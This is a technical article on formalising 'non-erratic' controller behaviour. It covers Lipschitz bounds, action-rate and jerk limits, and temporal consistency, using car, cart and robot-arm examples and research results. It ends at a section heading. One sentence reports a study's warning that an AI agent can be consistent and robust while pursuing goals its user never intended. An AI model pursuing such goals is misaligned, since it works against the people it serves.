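# Formalising non-erratic behaviour: Lipschitz bounds, jerk and action-rate limits, and consistency across time steps

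## What does it mean to say that a controller behaves erratically?

A controller, or policy, is a function that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. Older controllers are formulas that an engineer writes and can read. In many newer robots, drones and cars, the controller is a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of numerical settings that training adjusts, and nobody can tell from reading those numbers how it will respond to a given input. People who ride in such machines, or regulate them, want the controller not to behave erratically. Engineers usually formalise this in one of three ways. They limit how strongly the output reacts to changes in the input (a Lipschitz bound), how fast the output may change (a limit on the action rate or on jerk, the rate of change of acceleration), or how much decisions close together in time may differ (temporal consistency).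 A controller can meet one of these requirements and fail another.

The everyday word "erratic" is broader than all of these formal definitions. According to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*, the US road-safety regulator looked into robotaxis that people had filmed "driving erratically", and the incidents included both sudden braking and driving down the wrong side of the road. Sudden braking is a fault in how the controller's output changes, and it can injure people without a collision. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) reports injuries to test drivers from hard braking. Driving down the wrong side of the road is a different kind of fault, because a car can do it while steering steadily.

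### A car that must hold its lane

A self-driving car, for example, must stay in its lane and brake for obstacles. Its controller works in time steps of a tenth of a second. At each step *t*, the car and its surroundings are in some state *s*ₜ, which includes the car's position, heading and speed, where the other vehicles are, and how much grip the road has. The controller receives an observation *o*ₜ rather than the full state, say four numbers from the sensors: distance from the lane's centre, heading relative to the lane, speed, and distance to the nearest obstacle ahead. It returns an action *a*ₜ = π(*o*ₜ), here a steering angle and an amount of braking, where π denotes the controller.

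The action moves the car, the movement changes what the controller observes, and the controller uses the new observation to choose the next action. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop, and the resulting sequence of states and actions a trajectory. The standard example in Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, is an automatic emergency braking system whose loop consists of a camera, a neural network that recognises objects, a braking controller, the vehicle and the traffic around it.

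A norm, written ‖·‖, gives the size of the difference between two observations of four numbers each as a single number, which we need in order to call the difference "small". The most familiar is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squares. If two observations differ by 0.03 m in lane position and 0.04 m in obstacle distance, and in nothing else, the norm of the difference is 0.05. This norm weights a centimetre of lane position the same as a centimetre of obstacle distance, and if the heading differs too, it adds degrees to metres. Someone therefore has to choose a scale for each quantity, and every bound written with the norm depends on that choice.

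The loop matters because a controller's actions change what it observes next. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) shows this with about the simplest loop possible. The controller observes the gap between a one-dimensional position and a goal, and its action is added to the position. The ideal action equals the gap, which closes it in one step. Networks trained on this task by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a numerical reward, instead learned something close to an all-or-nothing response. Suppose such a controller only ever moves by a full unit, with the goal at 0 and the start at 0.4. It goes to −0.6, back to 0.4, and so on forever, even though the system has no noise or complicated physics. Mysore and colleagues note that on a real quadrotor drone, this sort of oscillation in an earlier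 design overheated the motors and could make the drone unflyable.

### Over-reaction, abruptness, disagreement

Suppose the car passes a parked van. In one run, the sensors measure the gap between the van and the car's path as 0.51 m, and over four steps the controller brakes at 0, 0, 0, 0 m/s². In another run, they measure 0.49 m, and it brakes at 3, 3, 3, 3 m/s². Braking is constant within each run, so the problem is visible only when the two are compared. A difference of 2 cm, which could easily be sensor error, determines whether the car brakes at all. This is over-reaction, in which a small difference in input causes too large a difference in output, and a Lipschitz bound addresses it.

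Now a child steps out from behind the van. The reported obstacle distance falls from 60 m to 15 m between two steps, and the braking goes 0, 0, 8, 8 m/s². The passengers feel an abrupt change, but the controller has not over-reacted, because its input also changed enormously. It added 8 m/s² of braking for 45 m of lost distance, which is less than 0.2 m/s² per metre, compared with 150 m/s² per metre in the van case. Abruptness concerns change over time, whatever the cause, and limits on action rate and jerk address it. Most people would want the controller to brake this suddenly here, which suggests a problem with such limits.

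Disagreement between time steps is another form of erratic behaviour. Suppose a car on an empty straight road stays 0.10 m off centre while its steering alternates between +0.5 and −0.5 degrees. Each change is only one degree, small enough to pass an ordinary rate limit, but every action reverses the one before it. A fixed function of the current observation cannot do this if the readings are identical, since equal inputs give equal outputs. Either the readings differ slightly, which makes this a case of over-reaction seen over time, or the controller contains memory or randomness. For policies of this kind, *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (2021) defines an action oscillation ratio, which is high when a policy tends to select different actions at consecutive steps.

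Decisions can also differ between runs. If the car meets the same obstacle five times, it might pass left, left, right, left, right, steering smoothly each time. When people call AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) erratic, they usually mean this. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same tasks five times each. They set the deliberate randomness to zero where the model allowed it, so the remaining variation came from things like rounding and server load. If a model solves a task in a fraction *p* of its runs, its consistency score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². Three successes in five give 0.04, while five or none give 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. Scores were low for all the models, including those released in 2026, and smaller models were often at least as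 consistent as larger ones. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes consistent failure from consistent success by sorting tasks into those an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none.

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness separately from consistency. A robust agent performs about as well when somebody rewords the instruction without changing its meaning. An agent that fails to do this is the closest equivalent in text to the car and the van.

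The word "erratic" covers all of these faults partly because they often occur together. The all-or-nothing controller in the toy loop jumps at a gap of zero, makes its largest possible move at every step, and reverses direction each time. But the faults in the examples above can easily occur separately, and fixing one can leave the others unchanged.

### Properties of the function and properties of trajectories

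Some requirements concern the controller as a function and must hold for every input in some set, even inputs the car may never produce. Others concern the trajectories the closed loop follows from the starting states of interest.

A controller can be discontinuous as a function and still steer smoothly on the road. For example, its steering might jump by 20 degrees when the car is exactly 3 m off centre, while the car starts near the centre and never drifts more than half a metre. The jump won't appear in any trajectory until a gust of wind or a broken sensor produces a reading of 3 m.

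The reverse also happens. Idealise the car so that the steering sets its sideways acceleration directly, and let the controller steer back towards the centre in proportion to the offset *y*, so that

*y*″ = −*k* *y*.

With *k* = 0.1 the function is gentle, since a metre of offset changes the action by only 0.1 m/s². But the car moves like a weight on a spring without friction. If it starts 1 m left of centre, it swings to 1 m right and back every 20 seconds, forever. Making *k* smaller slows the swing without shrinking it. A car 1.8 m wide in a lane 3.5 m wide has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so it crosses the lane line on both sides.

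Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, connect the two kinds of property in one formula. Let *J* be the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the controller's outputs with respect to its inputs, and let ε be the sensor noise, so that the observation is *s* + ε. Then

d*a*/d*t* = *J* (d*s*/d*t* + dε/d*t*).

Without noise, a controller's sensitivity to changes in the state affects its actions only in the direction the state is moving. Ahn and colleagues call low sensitivity in that direction temporal smoothness. Noise shifts the observation in unpredictable directions, so the controller then needs low sensitivity in every direction, which they call spatial smoothness. They argue that requiring spatial smoothness everywhere may also suppress changes of action that the task needs.

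Requirements also differ in how many runs it takes to show a violation. A single recording of the car is enough to show that its braking jumped, but showing that it over-reacted to the van requires comparing two runs. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues call single-run requirements trace properties and the rest hyperproperties. Properties that compare runs are also called relational properties. In their scheme, robustness around one fixed input is a trace property, while robustness for all inputs is a hyperproperty because it requires comparing pairs of runs.

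### Proof, test and penalty

A specification is a mathematical statement that a controller or its trajectories must satisfy. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, observe that behaving "as desired" is very ambiguous, and that resolving the ambiguity starts with a formal model in which a behaviour is a sequence of states. A specification then picks out the acceptable sequences. For the emergency brake, Seshia and colleagues write a specification that amounts to requiring the vehicle's distance to any object to exceed Δ whenever the vehicle is moving. This does not require smooth braking. "Braking changes by at most 1 m/s² per time step" is also a specification, and a controller can satisfy it without keeping that distance.

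To prove a specification of a closed loop, a verification program needs a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the specification. Ideally it either reports that the specification holds, sometimes with a proof, or returns a counterexample, which is an execution that violates the specification. For a learned controller, a positive result means that every trajectory from every starting state in a stated set satisfies the specification. This is a strong result, but it applies only to the environment as modelled, so a proof that assumes dry roads does not cover rain. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* treats environment modelling as a central difficulty, because in city traffic it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables, and a model loose enough to allow everything produces many violations that could never occur. A large part of the appeal of Lipschitz bounds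 is that they are a property of the function alone, so verifying one requires only the network and a set of inputs, with no model of traffic or tyres.

Testing means running the controller and measuring its behaviour, so the results cover only those runs. Falsification, a directed search for counterexamples, is a more targeted kind of test, but Manganaris and colleagues point out that finding no counterexample does not guarantee that none exists.

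A penalty acts earlier, during training. Mysore and colleagues subtract two terms from the quantity that training maximises. One grows when the actions at consecutive states differ, and the other grows when the actions at a state and at a slightly perturbed copy of it differ. Training then weighs smoothness against reward, so if a jump in the steering adds 1.0 to the reward and 0.3 to the penalty, training will tend to keep the jump. *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* points out that such penalties don't guarantee how smooth the resulting policy will be. A smoothness penalty is therefore a reason to expect a smoother controller, but someone still has to test or prove how smooth it is.

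*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares a neural network with a short, readable program that an algorithm fitted to imitate it. Both steer and accelerate a car in a racing simulator. The standard deviation of all steering actions over a race was 0.60 for the network and 0.13 for the program on one track, and 0.90 and 0.25 on a harder track. The paper also proves a bound for a program of the same kind. If the last six readings of the car's position on the track changed by less than 0.006 in total, then two consecutive steering actions differ by less than 0.11.

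The two results differ in what they measure and when they apply. Standard deviation measures how widely the steering ranged, so a controller that jitters slightly at every step can have a lower standard deviation than one that steers through a few long, wide bends. The proof concerns consecutive actions, and it holds on any track for every history of readings that meets its condition. It does not apply when the readings move by more than 0.006, whereas the recorded laps include those moments. There was no proof for the neural network, which had three layers of 600 units each. The verifier that the paper cites as its example had only handled networks up to 300 units wide.

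### What to ask of each formalisation

Any candidate definition of "not erratic" can be judged by which behaviour it excludes, which harm it still allows, and how hard it is to verify. For example, the limit of 1 m/s² per time step excludes a jump in braking from 0 to 8 m/s². It applies whether the obstacle is a child or a sensor fault, so full braking takes 0.8 seconds to build up in both cases.

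A controller that isn't erratic can still drive steadily down the wrong side of the road. It can also still brake needlessly beside the van, with the braking spread over three steps. Rabanser and colleagues give a similar warning about their own scores for agents, noting that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while it pursues goals its user never intended.

Checking the limit on a recorded drive takes one subtraction per time step. Proving that it holds for every drive is a different kind of problem, because the size of each change depends on the next observation, which depends on the car, the road and everything the network has done so far.

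## What does a Lipschitz bound say about a controller?

A Lipschitz bound avoids this difficulty because it concerns the function alone. For any two observations *o* and *o*′ from some set, it requires that

‖π(*o*) − π(*o*′)‖ ≤ *L* ‖*o* − *o*′‖

for a fixed number *L*. The smallest *L* that works for every pair in the set is the controller's Lipschitz constant. The two runs past the parked van, with their ratio of 150 m/s² per metre, show that the constant is at least 150. They can't show that it is at most 150, since some other pair of readings might be worse.

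The bound is meant to address a problem engineers meet on real robots. According to *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026), even slight observation noise can trigger extreme actions, making the robot oscillate or lose stability altogether.

### The constant is the steepest slope

For a controller with one input and one output, the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope of its graph. The ratio of the change in output to the change in input is the slope of the straight line between two points on the graph. That slope is an average of the graph's slopes between those points, so it can't exceed the steepest of them. If the two points are close enough together where the graph is steepest, the ratio is as near to the maximum as we like.

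With several inputs, the Jacobian *J* takes the place of the slope. Go from *o* to *o*′ in a straight line and add up the changes in the action along the way:

π(*o*′) − π(*o*) = ∫₀¹ *J*(*o* + *s*(*o*′ − *o*)) (*o*′ − *o*) d*s*.

The norm of a matrix, ‖*J*‖, is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. The integrand's length is therefore at most the largest ‖*J*‖ in the set times ‖*o*′ − *o*‖, and so is the integral's. No smaller bound holds, because where ‖*J*‖ is largest, a tiny step in the direction that *J* lengthens most changes the action by almost exactly ‖*J*‖ times the step's length. So *L* equals the largest ‖*J*‖ in the set, although that maximum is hard to compute for a real network.

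This argument works only if the straight line stays inside the set, which it always does if the set is convex. If the set consists of two separate pieces, a controller could steer at 0 degrees throughout one piece and 5 degrees throughout the other. Its Lipschitz constant would then be positive even though its Jacobian is zero everywhere in the set.

Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, *z*), which makes the whole network piecewise linear, with no derivative at the corners where two pieces meet. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, prove that the result still holds if one uses the Jacobians of the neighbouring pieces, and their averages, at each corner. The norm of an average is never larger than the largest norm among the Jacobians being averaged, so, as *LipBaB* (2021) points out, one can ignore the corners when computing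 the constant.

Software can still compute the wrong slope at a corner. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2*z* − max(0, *z*) + max(0, −*z*), which equals *z* and so has slope 1 everywhere. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0, so it returns a slope of 2 at *z* = 0. Jordan and Dimakis also prove that almost no networks have this defect.

### Global and local constants

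Let *y* be the car's distance to the right of the lane's centre in metres, and let the controller steer (in degrees, negative meaning left) as follows:

| Offset | Steering | Slope, ignoring the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 m | −2*y* | 2 degrees per metre |
| 0.5 to 1 m | 3 − 8*y* | 8 degrees per metre |
| beyond 1 m | −5 | 0 |

It does the same in mirror image to the left of the centre. The function has no jumps, and a small ReLU network can represent it exactly.

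The global constant, which covers all inputs, is 8 degrees per metre. A local constant covers only one region. Within half a metre of the centre it is 2, and beyond 1 m on either side it is 0. A position error of 2 cm can therefore change the steering by at most 0.16 degrees anywhere, and by at most 0.04 degrees while the car stays within half a metre of the centre. The local bound is more useful for ordinary driving, but it applies only if something else keeps the car in that region.

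*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) argues that no single constant suits every region of the input space, so a global limit can rule out the best controller. The steering function illustrates this. The car touches the lane line at an offset of 0.85 m, where this controller steers back at 3.8 degrees. If a designer imposes a global limit of 4 degrees per metre and leaves the gentle central part unchanged, the controller can steer back at no more than 2.4 degrees at the lane line. The limit weakens the correction where the car needs it most, even though the steering near the centre was already gentle.

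Some papers use "local" in a different sense. They fix one input, often a point from the training data, and compare it with each of its neighbours, but don't compare the neighbours with each other. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that this condition is weaker, using a function that equals *x* when *x* is rational and 0 otherwise. The function never differs from its value at zero by more than |*x*|, so it passes with *L* = 1 when zero is the fixed input, but it is discontinuous everywhere else. The same problem can occur in a controller that steers at −*y* degrees up to 0.3 m from the centre and at +*y* degrees beyond that. This controller also passes with *L* = 1 when the centre is the fixed input, but at 0.3 m its steering jumps by 0.6 degrees and turns the car away from the centre instead of towards it.

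### The number depends on norms and units

Suppose a controller with two inputs computes *a* = −(3*y* + 4θ), where θ is the car's heading in degrees. Its Jacobian is the row (−3, −4). With the Euclidean norm, *L* is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the designer measures the difference between two observations by its largest component (the maximum norm), both readings can change by a full unit at once, and *L* is 3 + 4 = 7. If the designer adds up the sizes of the components, the action changes most when only the heading changes, and *L* is 4. Each constant is correct for its norm. The maximum norm fits best when each sensor has its own error limit and several sensors could be at their limits at the same time. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) also allows one norm for inputs and another for outputs, so a full statement of a bound includes both.

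The value of *L* depends on the units, even with a single input. If the position sensor reports centimetres instead of metres, the constant of 8 degrees per metre becomes 0.08 degrees per centimetre, although the car drives exactly as before. If a regulation required *L* to be below 1 without naming units, this controller would pass in centimetres and fail in metres.

With several inputs, changing the units of one also changes how much each contributes to the Lipschitz constant. If *y* is in centimetres, the Jacobian of the two-input controller is (−0.03, −4). The Euclidean constant falls only from 5 to about 4.0001, but almost all of it now comes from the heading. A training method that reduced the constant would flatten the response to heading and barely change the response to position.

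Changing how the distance between states is measured can change what kind of requirement a Lipschitz bound imposes. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2024) measures the distance between two states in a run by the number of time steps between them. Consecutive states are then always 1 apart, however much the world has changed, so the Lipschitz condition limits how much the action can change per step.

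### Choosing the scales

A designer can make *L* meaningful by dividing each reading by the largest error its sensor makes in normal use. Suppose the position is accurate to 0.05 m and the heading to 0.5 degrees. In these units the Jacobian of the two-input controller is (−3 × 0.05, −4 × 0.5) = (−0.15, −2), and with the maximum norm *L* is 2.15, so sensor error can move the steering by at most 2.15 degrees. The heading sensor accounts for 2 of those degrees, so improving the position sensor would hardly help. If the designer allows noise to move the steering by at most 1 degree, and measures actions in units of that allowance, the requirement is *L* ≤ 1, which this controller fails.

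Others scale by the spread of the data. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, studied a tiny simulated drone modelled on a gliding seed. Its pitch angle ranged from −0.93 to −0.07 and its position from 0.48 to 41.7. A perturbation of 0.1 in each raw input would cover about 12% of the pitch range but only 0.2% of the position range, so they rescaled every input to lie between 0 and 1. One of their verification tools didn't support rescaling, so they had to build it into the network as extra layers. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) normalises observations and actions with statistics from the dataset before estimating a constant, which makes values comparable between tasks. Scaling by range is convenient, but it hides differences in sensor accuracy, which can be tenfold between two sensors with the same range.

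Even with well-chosen scales, a Lipschitz bound is a single number for all directions. In *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, He and Nakamura (2026) argue that such a number has no clear physical meaning for a robot that people may touch. In their humanoid, the network chooses target angles for the joints, and a fixed servo pulls each joint towards its target like a spring of stiffness *K*. If a person moves one joint slightly and the network shifts the target by a fraction *g* of that movement, the joint resists with an effective stiffness of *K*(1 − *g*). When the target stays where it was, *g* is 0 and the stiffness is *K*. When the target moves half as far in the same direction as the joint, *g* is 0.5 and the stiffness halves. When it moves half as far in the opposite direction, *g* is −0.5 and the stiffness rises to 1.5*K*.

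A Lipschitz bound on the network limits the size of *g* but not its sign, so it permits yielding and stiffening responses equally. Tightening the bound to zero brings the stiffness to *K*. To get a stiffness below *K*, the network must respond more to a push, in the yielding direction. He and Nakamura therefore derive a limit on the Jacobian from the stiffness they want in each direction.

### A weaker form that allows small jumps

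Much of the verification literature uses a tolerance instead of a ratio. For every pair of observations in a region,

if ‖*o* − *o*′‖ ≤ δ, then ‖π(*o*) − π(*o*′)‖ ≤ ε.

*A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* (2022) calls this (δ, ε)-global robustness. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same condition with δ and ε swapped. Its motivating example is adaptive cruise control, where similar readings should not lead to drastically different actions. An earlier paper, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), recommends this form for classifiers because neighbouring inputs on opposite sides of a border between two labels can't be required to get the same label. The condition instead requires the network's confidence in each label to differ by at most ε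 between them.

A Lipschitz bound implies a tolerance, because if *L* holds everywhere, inputs within δ of each other give outputs within *L*δ. A tolerance does not imply a Lipschitz bound, as a common kind of controller shows. Suppose the steering command is −2*y* degrees, with *y* in metres, rounded to the nearest half degree because the motor accepts only such commands. The command then changes in half-degree steps spaced 25 cm apart. Two readings within 2 cm of each other have at most one step between them, so the controller meets the tolerance δ = 0.02 m, ε = 0.5 degrees. But there is a step at *y* = 0.125 m, and two readings 1 mm apart on either side of it give commands that differ by half a degree, a ratio of 500 degrees per metre. If the readings are 0.01 mm apart, the ratio is 50,000. It grows without limit as the readings get closer, so no finite *L* is large enough.

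Whether a bound *L* is stricter than a tolerance depends on their values. A continuous controller with a slope of 30 degrees per metre has a finite Lipschitz constant, but it fails the tolerance that the staircase meets, because a 2 cm change in its input can change its steering by 0.6 degrees.

The tolerance also limits how much the action can change over larger distances. Two readings 1 m apart are separated by 50 intervals of 2 cm, and the steering changes by at most 0.5 degrees over each, so it changes by at most 25 degrees in total. In general, a distance *d* divides into fewer than *d*/δ + 1 intervals of length at most δ, so the action changes by at most (ε/δ)*d* + ε. This is a Lipschitz bound with *L* = ε/δ plus an allowance of ε for jumps. The allowance may be harmless, as with the motor, but if the car settles beside a step of the staircase, a millimetre of noise can flip the steering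 back and forth by half a degree at every time step. The chosen ε should therefore be a change that passengers and machinery can tolerate continually.

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compared the two forms on image classifiers by fixing each test image and varying its neighbours. They note that a model can meet a tolerance and fail the Lipschitz form for every *L*. This can't happen for a plain ReLU network with finite weights, since its slopes are finite, but its Lipschitz constant can still be far above any useful limit. None of their networks met their chosen Lipschitz limit on any image, but the networks trained towards that limit met the tolerance on 100% of clothing images and 97% of traffic signs. Practical constraints can also favour the tolerance. Kessler and colleagues trained their drone controller for the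 Lipschitz form but verified a tolerance, because they could not include the distance between the inputs in the formula they gave the verifier.

### What the bound excludes

A small Lipschitz constant prevents small sensor errors from causing large changes in the controller's output. If the car's braking has a constant of 10 m/s² per metre, a 2 cm error in the gap to the van changes the braking by at most 0.2 m/s², compared with 3 m/s² before. The all-or-nothing controller from the toy loop has no finite Lipschitz constant.

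Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, tested a Lipschitz bound on a simulated pendulum that a motor must swing up and balance. The best controller for this task is known to have sharp boundaries where the torque reverses direction. Their unrestricted network learned such boundaries, so a slight error in the measured angle or speed could reverse the torque. They compared it with a network whose layers keep *L* at or below 4. In undisturbed runs the bounded network did almost as well, scoring −157 against −153 on a scale where 0 is perfect. With small measurement errors designed to do as much damage as possible, the unrestricted network could not keep the pendulum upright, while the bounded one kept it up with minor wobbles. In the video game *Pong*, an unrestricted network lost to its opponent under very slight image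 noise, while a bounded one lost only at a noise level that would trouble a human player.

In the van case, a Lipschitz bound makes braking change gradually with the gap, but it doesn't determine at which gaps the car should brake. With a limit of 10 m/s² per metre, the car can't go from no braking to 3 m/s² unless the gap differs by at least 0.3 m. For gaps in the middle of that range, it will brake at around 1.5 m/s², which may be too little if the van blocks the path and is needless if it doesn't.

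A controller can satisfy a Lipschitz bound and still choose the wrong actions. Reversing the sign of every steering command makes the car steer away from the lane's centre instead of towards it, and adding 10 degrees to every command makes it turn off the road. Neither change affects the size of the difference between any two actions, so the Lipschitz constant stays the same.

### The closed loop can still oscillate

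A low constant limits how the action responds to an observation, but the motion of the system also depends on what the action does and how soon the controller learns of it. Consider a cart on a track whose position *x*, in metres, changes every tenth of a second according to

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) + 0.1 *u*(*t*),

where *u* is the speed that the controller commands. Let *u* = −10*x*, so that *L* is 10. Then *x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *x*(*t*) = 0, and the cart reaches its goal in one step and stays there.

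Now suppose that the position reading arrives one step late, and leave the controller unchanged. The command is −10*x*(*t*−1), and the motion becomes

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *x*(*t*−1).

If the cart has been standing at 1 m, its positions from then on are 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and 1 m, and this six-step cycle repeats forever. When the cart reaches zero, the controller is still responding to the previous step's reading of 1 m, so it pushes the cart past zero to −1 m. The sensor has no noise and the controller has no discontinuity. The controller is the same function, with the same Lipschitz constant, that brought the cart to rest in a single step.

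The constant of 10 also depends on the units of the action. If the designer describes the action as the distance to move per step, rather than as a speed, the same controller has a constant of 1. It is therefore more useful to compare *L* with the rest of the loop than to call it high or low on its own. For a controller of the form *u* = −*Lx*, the cart without delay settles for any *L* between 0 and 20. With one step of delay, it settles only for *L* below 10. At 10 it oscillates permanently, and above 10 the swings grow. With the same delay, it approaches the goal without overshoot only if *L* is 2.5 or less. These limits come from the equation of motion and the delay, so they cannot be determined from the controller alone.

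Barbara and colleagues saw the same kind of effect with their pendulum. With a delay of two samples, or 0.1 seconds, the unrestricted network could no longer balance the pendulum, but the network with *L* at or below 4 still could. Lowering the limit to 3 harmed performance, probably because no controller with so low a limit can do the task well. At the extreme, a controller that always gives the same command has a Lipschitz constant of zero, and it can't stop an upright pendulum from falling after the slightest disturbance.

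A guarantee about the closed loop therefore needs more than the Lipschitz constant. *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (2021) derives such a guarantee for controllers that imitate an expert by combining the learned controller's robustness with a bound on its training loss, which measures how far its actions depart from the expert's.

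## How are limits on action change and jerk written down?

The delayed cart oscillates forever, and nobody could tell this from its Lipschitz constant. A recording of its commands makes it obvious. They run −10, −10, 0, 10, 10, 0 m/s and then repeat, so the command often changes by 10 m/s within a tenth of a second. An action-rate limit excludes this directly. At every time step *t* it requires

|*a*ₜ − *a*ₜ₋₁| ≤ *r*

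for a fixed number *r*, whatever the controller observed. With *r* = 5 m/s, the cart violates the limit at four steps out of every six. But the limit concerns only the size of each change. If the same cart starts 0.4 m from its goal, it swings back and forth just as persistently, yet its command never changes by more than 4 m/s and it passes.

If the action has several components, such as steering and braking, it makes sense to give each its own *r*, since a single norm would mix their units.

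### First differences, second differences and jerk

The quantity *a*ₜ − *a*ₜ₋₁ is the first difference of the action. The second difference is the change in that change:

(*a*ₜ − *a*ₜ₋₁) − (*a*ₜ₋₁ − *a*ₜ₋₂) = *a*ₜ − 2*a*ₜ₋₁ + *a*ₜ₋₂.

Suppose a car enters a bend and its steering goes 0, 1, 2, 3 degrees. Every first difference is 1 degree and every second difference is 0. For the car on the straight road whose steering alternates between +0.5 and −0.5 degrees, the first differences also have size 1, but the second differences have size 2. Any rate limit that permits one of these steering patterns therefore permits the other. A limit of 1.5 degrees on the second difference permits the steady turn into the bend and excludes the alternation.

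Dividing the first difference by the time step, Δ*t*, gives a rate per second, which approaches the derivative d*a*/d*t* as the steps get shorter. If the derivative never exceeds *R* in magnitude, the action can't change by more than *R*Δ*t* in one step, so a limit on the derivative also limits the change between samples. The reverse isn't true, because a signal can swing widely between two samples that have the same value.

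The effect of a per-step limit also depends on the length of the step. At ten steps per second, a limit of 1 m/s² per step allows braking to change by 10 m/s² every second. If an engineer later runs the controller at fifty steps per second without changing *r*, braking can change five times as fast, so it is safer to state the limit per second.

Jerk is the third derivative of position, so computing it from recorded positions takes three rounds of differences. Yu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Residuals*, compute it for a robot arm's gripper at positions *p* as

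jerkₜ = ‖*p*ₜ₊₃ − 3*p*ₜ₊₂ + 3*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ‖ / Δ*t*³.

Their controllers output desired positions, but their jerk measurements use the positions that the gripper actually reached. The motion can be jerkier than the command if the machinery responds badly, or smoother if the machinery is sluggish. A specification therefore has to state whether it limits jerk in the command or in the motion.

### What the action controls

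The same inequality limits different things depending on what the action is. If the machine carries out its commands exactly, the correspondence is as follows:

| The action is a | Limiting the first difference limits | Limiting the second difference limits |
|---|---|---|
| position | speed | acceleration |
| speed | acceleration | jerk |
| force or acceleration | jerk | how fast the jerk changes |

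The limit of 1 m/s² of braking per tenth of a second is therefore a jerk limit of 10 m/s³. If the controller commanded speed instead and an engineer kept the same number, a limit of 1 m/s per step would allow an acceleration of 10 m/s², about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road. It would hardly limit jerk, because the speed could rise by 1 m/s in one step and fall by 1 m/s in the next, which is a jerk of 200 m/s³.

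Many robots don't carry out position commands exactly. In Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026), *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, the network chooses a target angle for each joint 30 times a second, and a separate controller pulls the joint towards its target in a simulation that runs at 120 steps a second. Suppose this controller applies 100 N m of torque for every radian between the joint and its target. When the target moves by 0.1 radians, the torque jumps by 10 N m at once, but the joint takes time to follow. According to the table, a limit on the change of a position command is a speed limit. Here it also limits sudden changes in torque, which someone holding the robot's arm would feel.

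Steering is also awkward because the jerk that a given steering-rate limit allows depends on the car's speed. At speed *v*, turning the front wheels by a small angle δ (in radians) produces a sideways acceleration of roughly *v*²δ/ℓ, where ℓ is the distance between the axles. If ℓ is 2.8 m, one degree of steering produces about 0.6 m/s² at 10 m/s and 5.6 m/s² at 30 m/s. A steering limit of one degree per second therefore keeps sideways jerk below about 0.6 m/s³ in town and 5.6 m/s³ on a motorway. To keep the jerk limit constant, the steering limit must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed.

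### Noise in a jerk measurement

Suppose that a gripper stands perfectly still while its position sensor errs by up to 1 mm in either direction. In the worst case, four successive errors are +1, −1, +1 and −1 mm, and the third difference adds them up to 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8 mm. At 20 samples per second, Δ*t* is 0.05 s, and the computed jerk is

8 × 0.001 / 0.05³ = 64 m/s³,

although nothing has moved. At 10 samples per second the same errors give at most 8 m/s³, and at 100 samples per second up to 8,000. Sampling too slowly has the opposite effect. If the gripper vibrates exactly 20 times a second and the log also records 20 positions a second, every recorded position is the same and the computed jerk is zero.

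Yu and colleagues measured the jerk of two learned controllers on a real arm that picks up half an orange and places it on a juicer, with 20 runs each at 30 steps per second. Over all steps, mean jerk was 88.0 m/s³ for one controller (standard deviation 132.1) and 46.3 m/s³ for the other (standard deviation 71.4). In their simulated task, the standard deviation was below the mean for every controller. They attribute the large spread on the real arm to differentiating the position logs without smoothing them. This is plausible because, at 30 steps per second, a position error of just over 0.2 mm can alone produce a jerk of 46 m/s³.

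However, steady noise probably isn't the whole explanation. If the errors followed a bell curve with the same spread at every step, the standard deviation would be at most about three quarters of the mean. A minority of steps must have had far larger values than the rest. These could be bursts of measurement error or real jolts when the gripper touched something, which can't be distinguished from the mean and standard deviation alone.

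Yu and colleagues also averaged the jerk within each run. The standard deviation of these averages was only 24.9 for the first controller and 12.2 for the second, so the second does seem to be smoother. Averaging removes scatter, but because the size of the jerk is never negative, measurement errors tend to push the average up rather than cancel out. The comparison between the controllers is therefore more trustworthy than either average as a measure of the arm's true jerk.

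A hard limit on such data would be even worse. With these means and standard deviations, both controllers must have exceeded 100 m/s³ at some steps, so a limit of 100 m/s³ would reject both without showing whether the arm ever jolted. A jerk limit is testable only if the sampling rate and filter are stated.

### Hard limits, averages and the smoothness score

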